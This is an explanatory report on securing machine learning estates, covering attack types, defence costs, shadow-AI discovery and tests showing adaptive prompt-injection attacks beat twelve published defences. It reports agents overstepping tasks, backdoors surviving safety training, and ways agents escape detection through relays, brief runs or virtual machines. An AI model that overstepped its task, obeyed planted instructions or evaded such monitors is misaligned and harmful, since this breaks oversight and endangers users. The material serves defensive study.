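# Why Security Teams Cannot Defend Every Machine Learning System at Once, and How They Choose What to Protect

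## Machine learning systems, the attacks on them, and the claim that not all can be defended

Machine learning is a way of building software in which a program, called a model, learns its behaviour from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Companies use models to flag fraudulent payments and forecast demand, and more recently to answer customers and carry out office tasks. A large organisation may run hundreds of machine learning systems, and a single security team is often responsible for them all. The systems a team is responsible for are its estate. The claim that no team can fully defend a large estate covers several different situations, and telling them apart requires knowing what the systems consist of and how attackers get in.

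### The parts of a system

A machine learning system is a trained model and the data, code, tools, accounts and infrastructure the model needs to work. *Principles for the security of machine learning* (2022), guidance from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), says the model is often just one component among many and advises designers to work out how its failure would affect everything around it.

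Take an online shop whose customer-service system can handle a complaint from start to finish. A customer writes that a kettle arrived broken; the system finds the order, checks the returns policy, pays a refund and sends a confirmation. It has these parts:

- Training data: the text from which the model learned, plus some thousands of old support chats on which the shop tuned it further.
- The model: a file of numbers, the weights, that training produced.
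- Serving code: the software that passes the customer's message to the model, adds the shop's standing instructions (the system prompt) and handles the reply.
- Retrieved documents: policies, product pages and customer reviews that the software looks up and pastes into the model's input.
- Tools: functions that the model can call, here order lookup, refunds and email.
- Credentials: the passwords and access keys with which those tools log in to the order database and the payment provider.
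- Suppliers: the company that trained the original model, the cloud host, and the authors of the code libraries underneath.

Each part gives an attacker somewhere to put something in or get something out. All these points together are the system's attack surface.

A machine learning system also includes the connections between its parts. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (Evtimov, Cui and colleagues, 2020) draws on full access to deployed systems with millions of users. It reports that flaws often came from the ordinary program logic that combined the outputs of several models. One model would fail to stop an invalid input, and the models after it then acted on data outside the range they could handle. Making each model more accurate would not have fixed this. The evidence comes from one company, before language models began to operate tools, but systems in which they operate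 tools have more of these connections.

### Agents and the Model Context Protocol

The shop's system is an agent, a system in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools. The serving code sends the model the customer's message and a list of available tools. The model returns the name of a tool and its inputs, such as an order number. The code runs the tool and adds the result to the model's next input. This loop repeats until the model writes a final reply, and each pass can bring in text that the shop did not write.

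Goel (2026), in *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents*, describes an agent as a model, a set of tools, the environment in which the tools run, and the privileges that come with that environment. Risk arises when the privileges exceed what the task needs and the tools make the excess available. For instance, an internal assistant that runs on company-wide credentials can, without any software bug, fetch source code for an employee who has no right to open it.

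Goel also ran a small experiment with an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5.1, testing it without defences in four scenarios of ten runs each. The agent overstepped its task in 40% of runs when it needed only to read and write files but also had a command line, and in 90% when a file contained planted instructions. It overstepped in every run of the two scenarios where its commands and scripts could reach secrets. The experiment tested only one model, in scenarios designed to bring out the problem, so the percentages don't estimate how often companies' agents go wrong, but they do indicate that it takes little to make an agent overstep.

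Developers used to write separate code to connect each agent to each tool. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) replaces that code with a common standard. The owner of a tool runs an MCP server, a program that offers the tool's functions in a fixed format, and any agent that supports the standard can call them. McCaffrey (2026), in *MCP Graduates to Enterprise Infrastructure*, calls MCP the standard method for connecting agents to tools, data and applications, less than two years after the AI company Anthropic released it as open source in November 2024. Model Context Protocol's *MCP joins Agentic AI Foundation* (2025) reports 10,000 active servers and over 97 million monthly downloads of the developer kits. By July 2026, downloads had passed 400 million a month, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026). All of these figures come from the protocol's backers, and automated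 builds download the same package repeatedly, so the figures are better evidence of growth than of the number of agents.

Each new connection gives a security team another tool, another credential and often another supplier to manage. The July 2026 version of the standard ties MCP servers more closely to companies' existing login systems, and in Anthropic's products an administrator can now approve a connector once for a whole organisation. A single approval is easier to supervise than thousands of separate ones, but a mistaken one affects more people.

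### How attackers get in

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US government's standards institute, classifies attacks partly by the access the attacker needs. This is the most useful way for defenders to sort attacks because it shows which part of the system they have to guard.

In an evasion attack, the attacker alters an input so that the model gives the wrong output. Attackers can submit these inputs through the same channel as ordinary users. In well-known demonstrations, small changes to images of stop signs made vision models classify them as speed limit signs. Evtimov and colleagues found that cruder tricks are more likely in practice and just as hard to stop. For example, a customer who wants a refund for an undamaged kettle can send a faked photograph.

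An attacker poisons a model by tampering with its training data. Developers of large models collect text and images from web addresses that no single party controls, and an attacker may be able to buy some of those domains and change their content. Poisoned examples can plant a backdoor, a word or phrase that makes the finished model misbehave whenever it appears. Vassilev and colleagues note that poisoning a fairly small share of the data can be enough. The shop's old support chats could also contain poisoned examples, because customers wrote half of them.

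Attackers usually steal a model or its data through the same query interface they use for evasion. They can send many queries and use the answers to build a model that performs about as well as the original, or get the model to repeat text it memorised in training. They can also extract the system prompt. For certain combinations of model and dataset, researchers extracted more than 60% of prompts with a small fixed set of queries.

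Prompt injection is text placed in a language model's input that makes it follow an attacker's instructions. It works because the model receives instructions and data in one stream, with nothing that reliably marks which is which, and no complete fix exists. A customer can type the text directly into the chat. In the indirect form, the attacker hides it in content that reaches the model through retrieved documents or tool results, such as a product review or an incoming email, and the victim is often the user the agent is working for. The attack does its damage through the agent's tools and credentials. For example, an agent that reads email can end up forwarding private messages to an outsider.

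Supply-chain compromise happens before the system reaches the firm, in a code library, a downloaded model or a third-party connector. Ordinary software has the same weakness, but a model is harder to inspect because nobody can read a file of weights the way a programmer reads source code. Vassilev and colleagues cite experiments in which backdoors survived both later tuning and additional safety training.

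Their taxonomy leaves out conventional attacks, such as those that use stolen passwords or unpatched servers, because older classifications cover them. A security team still has to deal with these attacks.

### What the security team does, and what its suppliers do

NIST, which published the taxonomy, divides security work into six functions: govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. Management sets the rules and the budget. The security team finds out what it has, prevents the attacks it can, watches for those that get through, and limits and repairs the damage. In December 2025 NIST released a preliminary draft that applies these functions to AI.

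The response stage is the least settled. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports on a workshop with more than 400 participants, some of whom warned that automated attacks and failing agents may move faster than human responders. Participants also asked for clear responsibilities across vendors, which matters because most firms did not train the models they run.

With language models, different companies often collect the data, train the model, host it and build the application. A firm that trains models holds the data and the weights, so it has to guard both, and only it can change how readily the model obeys planted instructions. A firm that uses someone else's model through a paid service can neither retrain it nor look inside. What it does control is what the model reads, which tools it may call and with whose credentials. The measures that Vassilev and colleagues,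 NCSC, and Evtimov and colleagues propose divide roughly along this line:

| Attack | The firm that trains the model | The firm that only uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Altered inputs | Trains on adversarial examples | Adds fixed rules that limit what a wrong output can cause; cuts off users after repeated suspicious inputs |
| Poisoned training data | Verifies downloads and filters the data | Checks any data it uses for its own tuning |
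| Theft of model or data | Limits queries; trains with privacy guarantees | Keeps sensitive data away from models that might leak it |
| Prompt injection | Trains the model to rank instructions by trust | Restricts the model's permissions and its contact with untrusted text |
| Supply-chain compromise | Documents where data and code came from | Scans what it downloads and treats the model as untrusted |

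The shop is somewhere in between because it rents its model, but once it tunes that model on its own support chats, it has a trainer's duty to check them. Much of the right-hand column is an application of least privilege, the practice of giving a system only the access its task needs.

### Three meanings of "infeasible"

A few symbols help to pin down the claim that some systems must go undefended. Suppose that a defence for one system costs *c* a year and lowers the yearly chance of a successful attack from *p* to *q*, and that such an attack would do damage *L*. The defence pays for itself if

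*c* < (*p* − *q*) × *L*.

"Infeasible" may mean that no available defence would bring *q* down to a level the firm can accept, whatever it spends. NCSC makes a claim of this sort when it writes that it will never be possible to assure complete security against adversaries. Some theory supports this. Vassilev and colleagues point out that widely used machine learning algorithms lack the kind of security proof that modern cryptography often has, and they cite a finding that if a model has any chance of behaving in an unwanted way, some prompt will bring that behaviour out. However, an attacker may not be able to find that prompt with reasonable effort, and Vassilev and colleagues hold that testing before release can put a successful attack beyond the effort or skill of many attackers. Some threats can also be limited provably. Differential privacy, a training method that adds calibrated noise,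 puts a mathematical limit on what an attacker can learn about any one record in the training data, though it reduces accuracy somewhat and does not stop anyone copying the model.

The claim may instead mean that a defence exists but the budget cannot cover every system. In an invented example, a defence costs £20,000 a year per system and cuts the yearly chance of an attack that would do £500,000 of damage from 10% to 4%. It saves £30,000 a year on average, so it is worth buying. Defending 200 such systems would cost £4 million a year, but a team with £1 million can protect only 50, leaving 150 without a defence that would save more than it costs. Farmer (2026), in *NIST Issues Preliminary Draft Of Cyber AI Profile*, writes that many organisations lack the dedicated resources to manage AI risks fully. She is a lawyer summarising a draft framework and gives no figures, so this is testimony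 that the problem is common, not a measurement of its size.

Finally, a defence may cost more than the loss it prevents. If the same protection cost £50,000, the shop should decline it even with money to spare. Evtimov and colleagues argue that perfect security is usually impossible and that defenders should aim to make attacks cost more than they yield. An attack that needs expensive equipment for a small gain already has a low *p*, so a costly defence against it will often cost more than the loss it prevents. Cost also limits formal verification, which proves mathematically that a program behaves as specified. Vassilev and colleagues report that, in fields such as avionics and cryptography, its very high cost has confined it mainly to uses where regulation demands it. The method is not yet ready for today's large models at any ordinary price, so the obstacle there is partly technical.

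The three situations call for different responses. Where no defence exists, spending more on filters will not solve the problem, and the firm has to change the design or drop the project. It could take the refund tool away from the agent, keep the agent from reading reviews, or have a person approve each payment. Where the budget is short, more money would help, and until it comes the team has to decide which systems to protect first. Where a defence costs more than it saves, it makes sense to accept the residual risk (the risk that remains after the chosen protections), record who accepted it, and review the decision when prices or stakes change.

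One system can raise all three problems. The shop cannot make its agent immune to planted instructions. It could afford to monitor this agent closely, but not every system it runs. And a proof that the agent never misjudges a photograph of a kettle would not be worth paying for.

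## Finding out which AI systems exist and who is responsible for them

A team that can defend only 50 of its 200 systems has to know about all 200 to choose well. If its list is incomplete, it may leave an agent that can pay out money unprotected because nobody mentioned it. The team also needs facts about each system, such as which data it reads and whose credentials it uses, to weigh the cost of a defence against the loss it prevents. It therefore has to start with an inventory, a maintained list of systems with those facts.

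Companies struggled to keep lists of the software they use long before AI. Employees often adopt software without asking the IT department, a practice called shadow IT, and shadow AI is the same practice with AI tools and agents. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *Detecting Shadow AI*, cite Klotz and colleagues, who reviewed 107 studies of ordinary software and concluded that chief information officers vastly underestimate how much shadow IT their companies have. A company must find a shadow system before it can decide what to do with it. Canale and Soulis also cite Fürstenau and colleagues, who followed 27 shadow systems after their discovery and found that companies phased them out, replaced them, or kept them under the management of the IT department or a business unit.

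Agents may make the problem grow faster, because they leave scripts, scheduled tasks and MCP servers behind them, and some of these call a model themselves and can create more. Canale and Soulis describe the process with a simple model. Let *X*ₜ be the number of unapproved items in month *t*, and *A*ₜ the number of employees who use an unapproved agent. Each of those employees creates *ρ* items a month. A fraction *φ* of the existing items are agents, which create *σ* new items each, and the company retires a fraction *δ* of the stock. Then

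*X*ₜ₊₁ = (1 − *δ* + *σφ*) *X*ₜ + *ρA*ₜ.

If *σφ* is larger than *δ*, the stock grows exponentially. Suppose the agents among the items add 10% to the stock each month and the company retires 5%. The stock then grows by 5% a month on top of whatever employees add. If the company retires 15% instead, and each employee adds half an item a month, the stock levels off at 0.5 / (0.15 − 0.10) = 10 items per employee. These numbers are illustrative. Canale and Soulis know of no measurement of *σ*, so no one can use the model to tell whether a real company is near the threshold. The model does show why discovery matters, because although some items fall out of use by themselves, a company can deliberately retire only those it has found.

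### What each way of looking can find

Purchase records are an easy place to start. Invoices and subscriptions list the AI products the company pays for, and usually the person who ordered them. They miss anything free, including public AI tools and models downloaded at no charge. In a 2025 survey of 48,000 people by Gillespie and colleagues, cited by Canale and Soulis, 58% of employees regularly used AI at work, and those who did relied more on free public tools (70%) than on tools from their employer (42%). An agent built in-house may appear only as part of a single bill that covers every application using the same model provider.

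The company's cloud accounts show what its own developers have deployed. Amazon and Microsoft, for instance, resell access to language models through their cloud platforms, and an administrator can look up which projects use those models. This is a good way to find systems built by official teams, but it doesn't cover a personal account, an API key bought directly from a model provider, or anything that runs on a laptop.

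Network traffic covers more people. Many companies send web traffic through a proxy, a server that records which sites employees' machines contact, and compare the addresses with a catalogue of known services. Microsoft's catalogue has more than 31,000 applications, and its product cannot discover unlisted ones. The method works fairly well for chatbots in a browser. It works less well for agents, because the proxy records a connection to a model provider but not the program that opened it, so an approved application and an unapproved script look the same. Laptops outside the office may bypass the proxy, and a model that runs on the laptop itself produces no outside traffic.

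Researchers can learn more from encrypted traffic by studying the size and timing of its packets. One method cited by Canale and Soulis identified which agent had produced the recorded traffic with an F1-score of 0.866 (1 means no errors). However, the method needs a recording point on the network and a model trained for the agents in question. It returns a probability and does not identify the user or process.

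Most large companies also have software on each laptop that lists the installed programs. It works wherever the laptop is and will show a desktop assistant or an AI code editor, but not an agent that has no installer. A working agent can be a few dozen lines of Python, and the list then shows only Python, which is on every developer's machine anyway. A program's presence on the list also doesn't prove that anyone uses it. Microsoft's security software for laptops now looks for AI agents specifically, but it works from a list of known products, so it misses these scripts too.

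The remaining method is to ask staff. They can explain what a system is for, what data it handles and who looks after it, which no scan can fully establish. But many employees don't want to disclose their use of AI. In the survey by Gillespie and colleagues, 44% of employees said they had used AI in ways that broke company policy, and 61% had avoided revealing that they used it. Microsoft and LinkedIn's 2024 survey of 31,000 people found that 52% of those who used AI at work were reluctant to admit using it for their most important tasks. Even honest employees may not know about a server that their AI agent installed for its own use.

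Suppose someone in the online shop's marketing department writes a script that reads new product reviews every morning, sends them to a model through a little-known reseller, and runs commands to update a spreadsheet. The reseller is free, so there is no invoice, and nothing runs in the shop's cloud account. If the laptop is in the office, the proxy records an address, but one that is not in its catalogue. The software list shows Python but not the script. Unless the employee mentions it, the shop has an agent that reads text written by strangers, has an employee's access rights and is not in any inventory.

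### A test of detecting agents on laptops

Canale and Soulis built a detector for cases like this and published their test of it in November 2026. They first sorted agent software into nine classes. Seven consist of recognisable products or packages: command-line coding agents, desktop agents, code editors built around AI, assistants inside ordinary editors, programs that run models locally, AI-driven browsers, and frameworks for building agents. The other two are home-made agents and the infrastructure that agents use, such as MCP servers.

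The taxonomy also lists six kinds of evidence on a laptop: the program's identity, its running processes, its network connections, installation records, configuration files, and traces of past use. On the test laptop, the commercial coding agent Claude Code left all six kinds, while a home-made Python agent left only a connection to a model provider and a command shell (a program that runs typed commands).

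Nameless agents are hard to recognise by their behaviour, because ordinary developer tools also keep a connection open and run commands. The package installer npm, for example, downloads files and runs commands to set them up. Canale and Soulis distinguish a running program's behaviour from the names of the software and services involved. They define an agent's "behavioural twin" as a harmless script that runs the same commands and makes connections in the same pattern, but to a software library instead of a model. A detector that considers only behaviour must give the same result for both, so it either misses the agent or raises a false alarm about the script. A detector could still use finer details, such as the rhythm in which a model streams its reply, but Canale and Soulis did not test one that does.

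Their own program, Agent Detector, combines behaviour with identity. It runs on Windows once an hour and checks which programs are connected to a known model service, using a catalogue of 184 addresses and address ranges and the DNS cache, Windows' short-lived record of which internet names the machine has looked up. If a connected program has also started a command shell, the detector reports a probable agent. It separately looks for signs of 39 known tools, for MCP servers and for models running locally. It never blocks anything, but the user has to acknowledge a notice that the tool is unapproved.

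Canale and Soulis tested the detectors on 12 synthetic agents they wrote and 9 harmless workloads, including three behavioural twins and five ordinary developer tasks. Most of the agents sent harmless commands to a shell and contacted a real model provider every few seconds with an invalid key, so no model ever answered. The researchers ran everything five times on one laptop with a normal user's rights, and the table counts what each detector found in most of the runs. The three simpler detectors were written for comparison.

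| Detector | Agents found (of 12) | Harmless workloads flagged (of 9) |
|---|---|---|
| Looks for known program names | 0 | 0 |
| Looks for a script interpreter with a web connection and a shell | 9 | 4 |
| Looks for any program with a web connection and a shell | 10 | 4 |
| Agent Detector | 12 | 0 |

Both behavioural rules flagged all three twins and the npm installation. They missed an agent that used a local model and another that controlled a browser instead of a shell. The name-based detector could not detect any of the synthetic agents, because none of them was a product. When the researchers repeated the test with administrator rights, Agent Detector found 11 of the 12 agents, again without a false alarm.

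Agent Detector's perfect score is weak evidence because the test was so small. It found 12 out of 12 agents, but the 95% confidence interval for its detection rate runs from 74% to 100%. It caught two of the agents in only three of the five runs. The researchers had also corrected two of its rules after seeing earlier results on the same test. One rule had caused a false alarm and the other had made it miss four agents, so those cases no longer tested it fairly.

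Timing probably matters most. The test scanned each agent within seconds of its start, while most of the agents kept their connections and shells open. In a separate trial, 15 of 40 scans at random moments (38%) found an agent that connected only now and then. The detector also missed connections because of limits in the DNS cache. Many providers use delivery networks whose addresses they share with unrelated websites, so the detector can recognise a connection only while the Windows DNS cache holds its domain name. In three six-minute trials with four such providers, it recognised no connection after 295 seconds, although all the agents were still connected. For OpenAI the limit was about a minute. An hourly scan would usually miss an agent that keeps one such connection open. Anthropic publishes addresses that it reserves for its own service, and connections to those remained recognisable.

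The detector entirely missed an agent that reached its model through an unknown relay, one that ran for five seconds between scans, and one inside a Linux virtual machine on the same laptop. The marketing script, with its little-known reseller, resembles the first of these, so even this detector might miss it. Canale and Soulis suggest continuously recording new processes and connections to catch short-lived agents, and using network controls for relays. They tested artificial agents on one laptop, so their results indicate which evidence works for which kind of agent, but not how many agents a company would find.

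A company that installs such a detector is also monitoring its employees. Each scan takes only about 0.15 seconds and reads no prompts or files, but hourly reports on a named person's tools together show when that person worked with an agent. Canale and Soulis think that under EU data protection law a company should expect to carry out an impact assessment first. In France, a company with at least fifty employees must also consult its works council.

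### How many systems companies run

Good counts of AI systems per company are scarce. HiddenLayer, a security vendor, put the number at 1,689 models per company in 2024, but that figure doesn't cover the agents and MCP servers that companies have added since.

The largest data sets from 2026 come from another vendor, Snyk, which sells security software to developers and scans its customers' code repositories (stores of source code). The first volume of Snyk's *2026 State of Agentic AI Adoption* (2026) reports 0.24 models per repository, or 0.68 AI components counting everything around the models as well. The second volume covers 1.39 million repositories from more than 3,000 enterprise accounts, or about 460 per account. At the first volume's densities, 460 repositories would contain around 110 models and 315 components. This is only a guess at the order of magnitude, because a few very large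 customers could dominate the average, the same model may appear in many repositories, and the scans miss anything employees run without storing it in a repository.

It is harder to tell how much of this security teams know about. Snyk's *Enterprises Are Blind to Two-Thirds of Their Own AI Attack Surface* (2026) claims that most security programmes see only about a third of their organisation's AI footprint. The third seems to come from comparing models with all components, since 0.24 is 35% of 0.68. Virtualization Review's *Snyk Finds Agentic AI Stacks Outgrowing Model Inventories* (2026) likewise describes the footprint as about three times as large as an inventory of models alone would suggest. If that is the comparison, the figure measures how much a team would miss by listing only models, not how many systems security teams have failed to find.

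The same research found agentic architectures in 33% of the accounts. Agent software is more common on developers' machines. Snyk examined nearly 10,000 developer environments in June 2026 and found, as quoted by Canale and Soulis, that 50.8% of developers had at least one MCP server installed and 43% used two or more AI coding environments. Some of the servers were missing from the company's central inventory. The sample included early adopters of Snyk's own security product, who may well use more AI tools than other developers.

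None of this shows what share of agents are unsanctioned, and the best available figures count people instead of systems. In Microsoft and LinkedIn's 2024 survey, 78% of those who used AI at work brought their own tools. Those tools were mostly chatbots, so a company can't assume a similar share for agents. Canale and Soulis propose measuring the share of unsanctioned agents by running their detector silently in a real company for a few weeks.

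*Agentic AI Goes Mainstream in the Enterprise*, an OutSystems survey of nearly 1,900 IT leaders published in April 2026, found that 94% were concerned about the uncontrolled spread of AI and 12% had a central platform to manage it. OutSystems sells a product for this purpose, so it has a commercial interest in both figures. IBM, which sells security products, reported in 2025 that one in five of the breached organisations it studied had suffered a breach involving shadow AI, and that only 37% had policies to manage AI or detect shadow AI.

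### Who answers for a system

Once a company has found a system, it has to make someone responsible for protecting it. For the shop's refund agent, that could be the data scientists who tuned the model, the web developers who wrote the serving code, the customer-service department that chose the documents, or the finance team that issued the payment credentials. An attack can involve the work of all of them. For example, one team might collect poisoned training data that does its damage when another team runs the finished model.

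Mink, Kaur and colleagues (2023), in *Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy*, interviewed 21 data scientists and engineers about why companies so rarely defend their models. They recruited participants from several industries and five continents through the freelancing site Upwork, without mentioning security in advance. They found three kinds of barrier: practitioners had little reason or material to learn about attacks on models, could not judge the risk to their own systems, and worked in companies whose structure and goals hindered defences.

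Responsibility for defending models was often unclear. Only one participant reported a dedicated team for attacks on models. Others assigned the job to security staff, IT staff, web developers or the owner of the company. "It's not my problem, actually," one engineer said. A data science manager in banking trusted the security team to be the first line of defence, but said the two teams had never worked on a project together. This is dangerous because a security team that guards the network and servers won't necessarily notice a customer extracting data from a model through ordinary queries.

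Companies also expect their suppliers to secure machine learning systems. Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Machine Learning - Industry Perspectives*, interviewed a developer and a security specialist at each of 28 organisations. Many security analysts assumed that widely used machine learning libraries were already resistant to attack, and one organisation that rented its models expected the provider to make them robust, although a provider can do only part of this work.

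A written record could at least name the person in charge. However, Appel (2025) found in *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* that the common formats for documenting models and datasets leave out security, and she proposes adding a section for it. Developers often don't fill in the existing formats either. Appel cites research by Liang and colleagues in which fewer than half of the models studied had a model card, a short standard description, and fewer than 20% of the cards covered risks and limitations. An inventory built from such documents would lack much of the information a security team needs most. Mink and colleagues recommend appointing people within machine learning teams to promote security there.

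### Whether practitioners have the skills

An owner also has to know what to do. Kumar and colleagues are best known for finding that 25 of the 28 organisations they studied lacked the right tools to secure their machine learning systems. That figure comes from the paper's introduction, which seems to count three government bodies that did not answer satisfactorily as lacking tools. The detailed results leave them out and give 22 of 25, which is nearly the same proportion. Only 5 of the 28 had working knowledge of attacks on machine learning, and 6 were ready to assign staff to the problem. Most of the organisations were large, and 22 worked in security-sensitive fields such as finance and health care, where one would expect better preparation.

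Three years later, nearly half of the 21 freelancers in Mink and colleagues' study had never heard of such attacks. Only one had ever implemented a defence, one had tested a model against attackers before release, and none monitored for attacks. Some who knew about the attacks misunderstood them. One participant, whose company offered its models to customers over the internet, believed that only an intruder in the company's internal systems could feed the models altered inputs, when any customer could have tried it. The sample is too small to give reliable percentages, but the interviews show how a competent data scientist can leave a model open to attack without realising it.

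The most recent study of this kind, *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (Kakkad, Chung and colleagues, February 2026), is smaller still, with 12 professionals surveyed online. Those with education or work experience in security were more likely to worry about attacks on models, with p-values of 0.017 and 0.035. (A p-value is the probability of a pattern at least this strong if there were no connection.) The researchers concluded that machine learning education and experience were not correlated with worry, with p-values of 0.101 and 0.056. That conclusion is too strong, because ten of the twelve had worked in machine learning, which left almost nobody to compare them with, and 0.056 only just misses the usual cut-off of 0.05. The researchers also recruited some of the participants at a 2023 conference for women in cybersecurity, so the answers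 are older than the publication date suggests and the group is unusual.

They also gave 15 students two capture-the-flag exercises, in which players attack a practice system to find a hidden code. In one, the students had to poison a bakery chatbot's training data so that it would misclassify a cookie. Nearly all had done such exercises before, and nine had learned about web attacks from them, but only one had learned about attacks on machine learning. After the two new exercises, more students disagreed with the statement that machine learning and security are unrelated. The volunteers were security enthusiasts, so the exercises might work less well for the data scientists who most need them.

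Companies appear to be paying more attention. The World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026* (2026), written with the consulting firm Accenture, reports that 64% of organisations have a process for assessing the security of AI tools before deploying them, up from 37% a year earlier. Of all organisations, 40% repeat the assessment periodically and 24% do it once, which leaves about a third with no process. According to AB magazine, the survey had 804 respondents from 92 countries, including executives, academics and public-sector security leaders.

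This makes the 2020 picture of companies with almost no means of protection look dated, at least for AI tools that a company buys and officially introduces. It is weaker evidence of how well companies assess those tools. Respondents reported that a process existed, which could mean anything from a supplier questionnaire to a serious attempt to break in, and the survey did not test whether the assessments find anything. It also doesn't show that anyone is responsible for the tools, because a company can assess a tool before launch and still have nobody in charge of it a year later. The script on the marketing employee's laptop would get no assessment, because nobody officially deployed it.

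## Why protecting one machine learning system does little for the next

With ordinary software, a team can often fix a security problem once and reuse the fix. If 50 of its websites run the same vulnerable code library, the library's developers publish a corrected version and the team installs it on each site. Defences for machine learning systems can seldom be reused this way. A defence that works for one model and one task may fail for a different model or task, or on the same system once attackers improve.

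### A learned weakness has no faulty line

Suppose the online shop's order page contains an old-fashioned coding error. It takes whatever a customer types in the order-number box and pastes it into a database command. A customer who types SQL, the language of database commands, instead of a number can make the database run it. This attack is called SQL injection. A programmer can fix the error by replacing the line that does the pasting with a parameterised query, which keeps the command separate from the customer's text, so the database never runs that text as a command, whatever it contains.

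The shop's refund agent is open to prompt injection, which looks like the same kind of error as SQL injection. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025, David C, a technical director at the NCSC, argued that this resemblance is dangerous because many security professionals expect to fix prompt injection the way they fixed SQL injection. A database processes commands and data differently, so a programmer can keep them separate. A language model only predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) from all the text so far, so there is no such separation to enforce. He concludes that prompt injection may never be fully mitigated in the way SQL injection can be.

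To defend against prompt injection, developers can train a model to give priority to trusted instructions, mark the untrusted text, or scan it for attacks. In David C's view, all of these try to add a distinction between instructions and data that the technology lacks. He calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program with high privileges that a less privileged attacker tricks into acting for him. Programmers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but with a language model they can only make the attack less likely to succeed and less harmful when it does. He advises firms to treat prompt injection as a residual risk, and to reconsider using a language model where they cannot tolerate that risk. His argument is based on how current models work, so it would not apply to a future design that separated instructions from data.

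Other learned weaknesses are also hard to patch. Developers usually correct a model's mistake by training it on more examples, which can change its behaviour on other inputs. Evtimov and colleagues compare this to whack-a-mole, because developers retrain the model on the latest attack and attackers move on to inputs the new examples don't cover.

A retrained model may also take a long time to reach users. In the deployed systems that Evtimov and colleagues examined, other code relied on a model's outputs following a certain statistical pattern. Where systems stored those outputs, engineers had to run the old model alongside the new one until the new one had processed enough data. As a result, exploitable flaws often persisted for long periods. Evtimov and colleagues found it more practical to leave the model unchanged and surround it with separate guards that engineers can update quickly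 when a new attack appears.

An attacker doesn't need many flaws. Goodfellow (2019), in *A Research Agenda*, points out that someone who finds a single mistake can repeat it indefinitely. If a model gets a fraction *r* of ordinary inputs wrong, an attacker needs about 1/*r* attempts to find a mistake. If he then repeats it for the rest of *m* inputs, the error rate is about

(*m* − 1/*r*) / *m*.

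A model that is right 98% of the time has *r* = 0.02, so the attacker needs about 50 attempts to find an input it gets wrong. If he then repeats that input, the model's error rate over 10,000 inputs is 99.5%. To keep that rate down to 5%, the shop would need a model that gets only about one ordinary input in 10,000 wrong. This assumes that the model always gives the same answer to the same input and that nobody blocks the repeats. The shop could block them by refusing a photograph of a broken kettle that it has already seen, but improving the model's accuracy from 98% to 99% would only raise the search from 50 attempts to 100.

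### Twelve defences against attackers who adapt

Developers of defences have often tested them against a fixed list of known attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere instead tested 12 published or commercial defences with adaptive attacks, which take the defence into account. Ten were meant to stop prompt injection. The other two, RPO and Circuit Breakers, were meant to stop jailbreaks, in which the user tries to make a model break its developer's rules.

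| Approach | Defences | Adaptive attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Add wording that reminds the model of its task or rules | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | 95–99% |
| Train the model on examples of attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | 96–100% |
| Scan inputs or outputs with a second model | Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard, Model Armor | 71–94% |
| Run a hidden check that the attacker is not supposed to know | Data Sentinel, MELON | Over 80% and 95% |

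Nasr and colleagues followed the test procedure from each defence's original paper and added some benchmarks. They tested most of the prompt injection defences on AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks in which an agent handles email, calendars, travel bookings and the like while reading text that may contain planted instructions. The automated attacker had up to 800 attempts at each of 80 AgentDojo cases. The researchers also held a competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. They gave their attackers ample computing power because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken at all, not how much computing power that would take.

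Attacks got past all 12 defences. Ten of them failed against at least 90% of attacks. PIGuard did best, but 71% of attacks still succeeded against it. The attack on Data Sentinel bypassed it every time, and the hijacked model then did the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy. Most of the papers that introduced these defences had reported attack success rates near zero.

A fixed test can be very misleading. AgentDojo's standard attack never succeeded against an undefended GPT-5 Mini, but the adaptive attack succeeded in 75% of cases. A developer who put a useless filter in front of the model and ran only the standard attack would have recorded perfect protection.

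The percentages in the table can't be used to rank the defences, because the researchers used different benchmarks and models for different defences. Their automated attacker got feedback that an outsider might not have, such as a filter's confidence score, but it often needed few attempts. When it succeeded against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, the median number of attempts was 13 without a defence and 46 with PIGuard. The researchers left out designs that plan the agent's actions before it reads any untrusted text, because an attack on them was bound to fail in most of the chosen cases. They note that such designs suit only a limited set of tasks.

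### The same defence on another model or task

The AgentDojo results also show that a defence can protect one model much better than another. Spotlighting, which marks parts of the input so that the model can tell which text to trust, cut the success rate of adaptive attacks on GPT-5 Mini from 75% to 47%. On Gemini 2.5 Pro and Meta's Llama 3.3, it cut the rate only from 100% to 99%. It also reduced the share of ordinary tasks that Llama completed from 57% to 39%, whereas GPT-5 Mini completed slightly more. A team that tested Spotlighting only on GPT-5 Mini would have had good reason to recommend it, without learning that it barely protects the other two models.

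How well a defence works also depends on the task. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defences on five models with an automated attacker that learned only whether each attempt succeeded. It grouped users' requests by how much they left unspecified. "Change my address to 1234 Maple Street" gives both the action and the details. "Pay the bill in this file" gives only the action, and "do everything on my to-do list" leaves the action open too. When PIGuard protected the model GPT-4o-mini, attacks succeeded in 17.3% of cases where the request gave both the action and the details, and in 54.2% of cases where it left the action open.

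Filters like PIGuard look for text that reads like an instruction. If an agent takes its tasks from a document, an attacker can write a false task that looks like the real ones. In the shop, an agent that updates a customer's address on request and an agent that works through a folder of complaints could use the same model and filter, but the second would still be much easier to attack.

Some defences work very well for one kind of task but are irrelevant to another. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a test of nine set-ups with more than 20,000 adaptive attacks that tried to extract secrets from a model. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. Ordinary program code that checked the model's answers before users saw them let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. Such a check suits this task because the developer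 knows in advance which secrets to look for. The shop can't write an equally simple check for whether a refund claim is honest.

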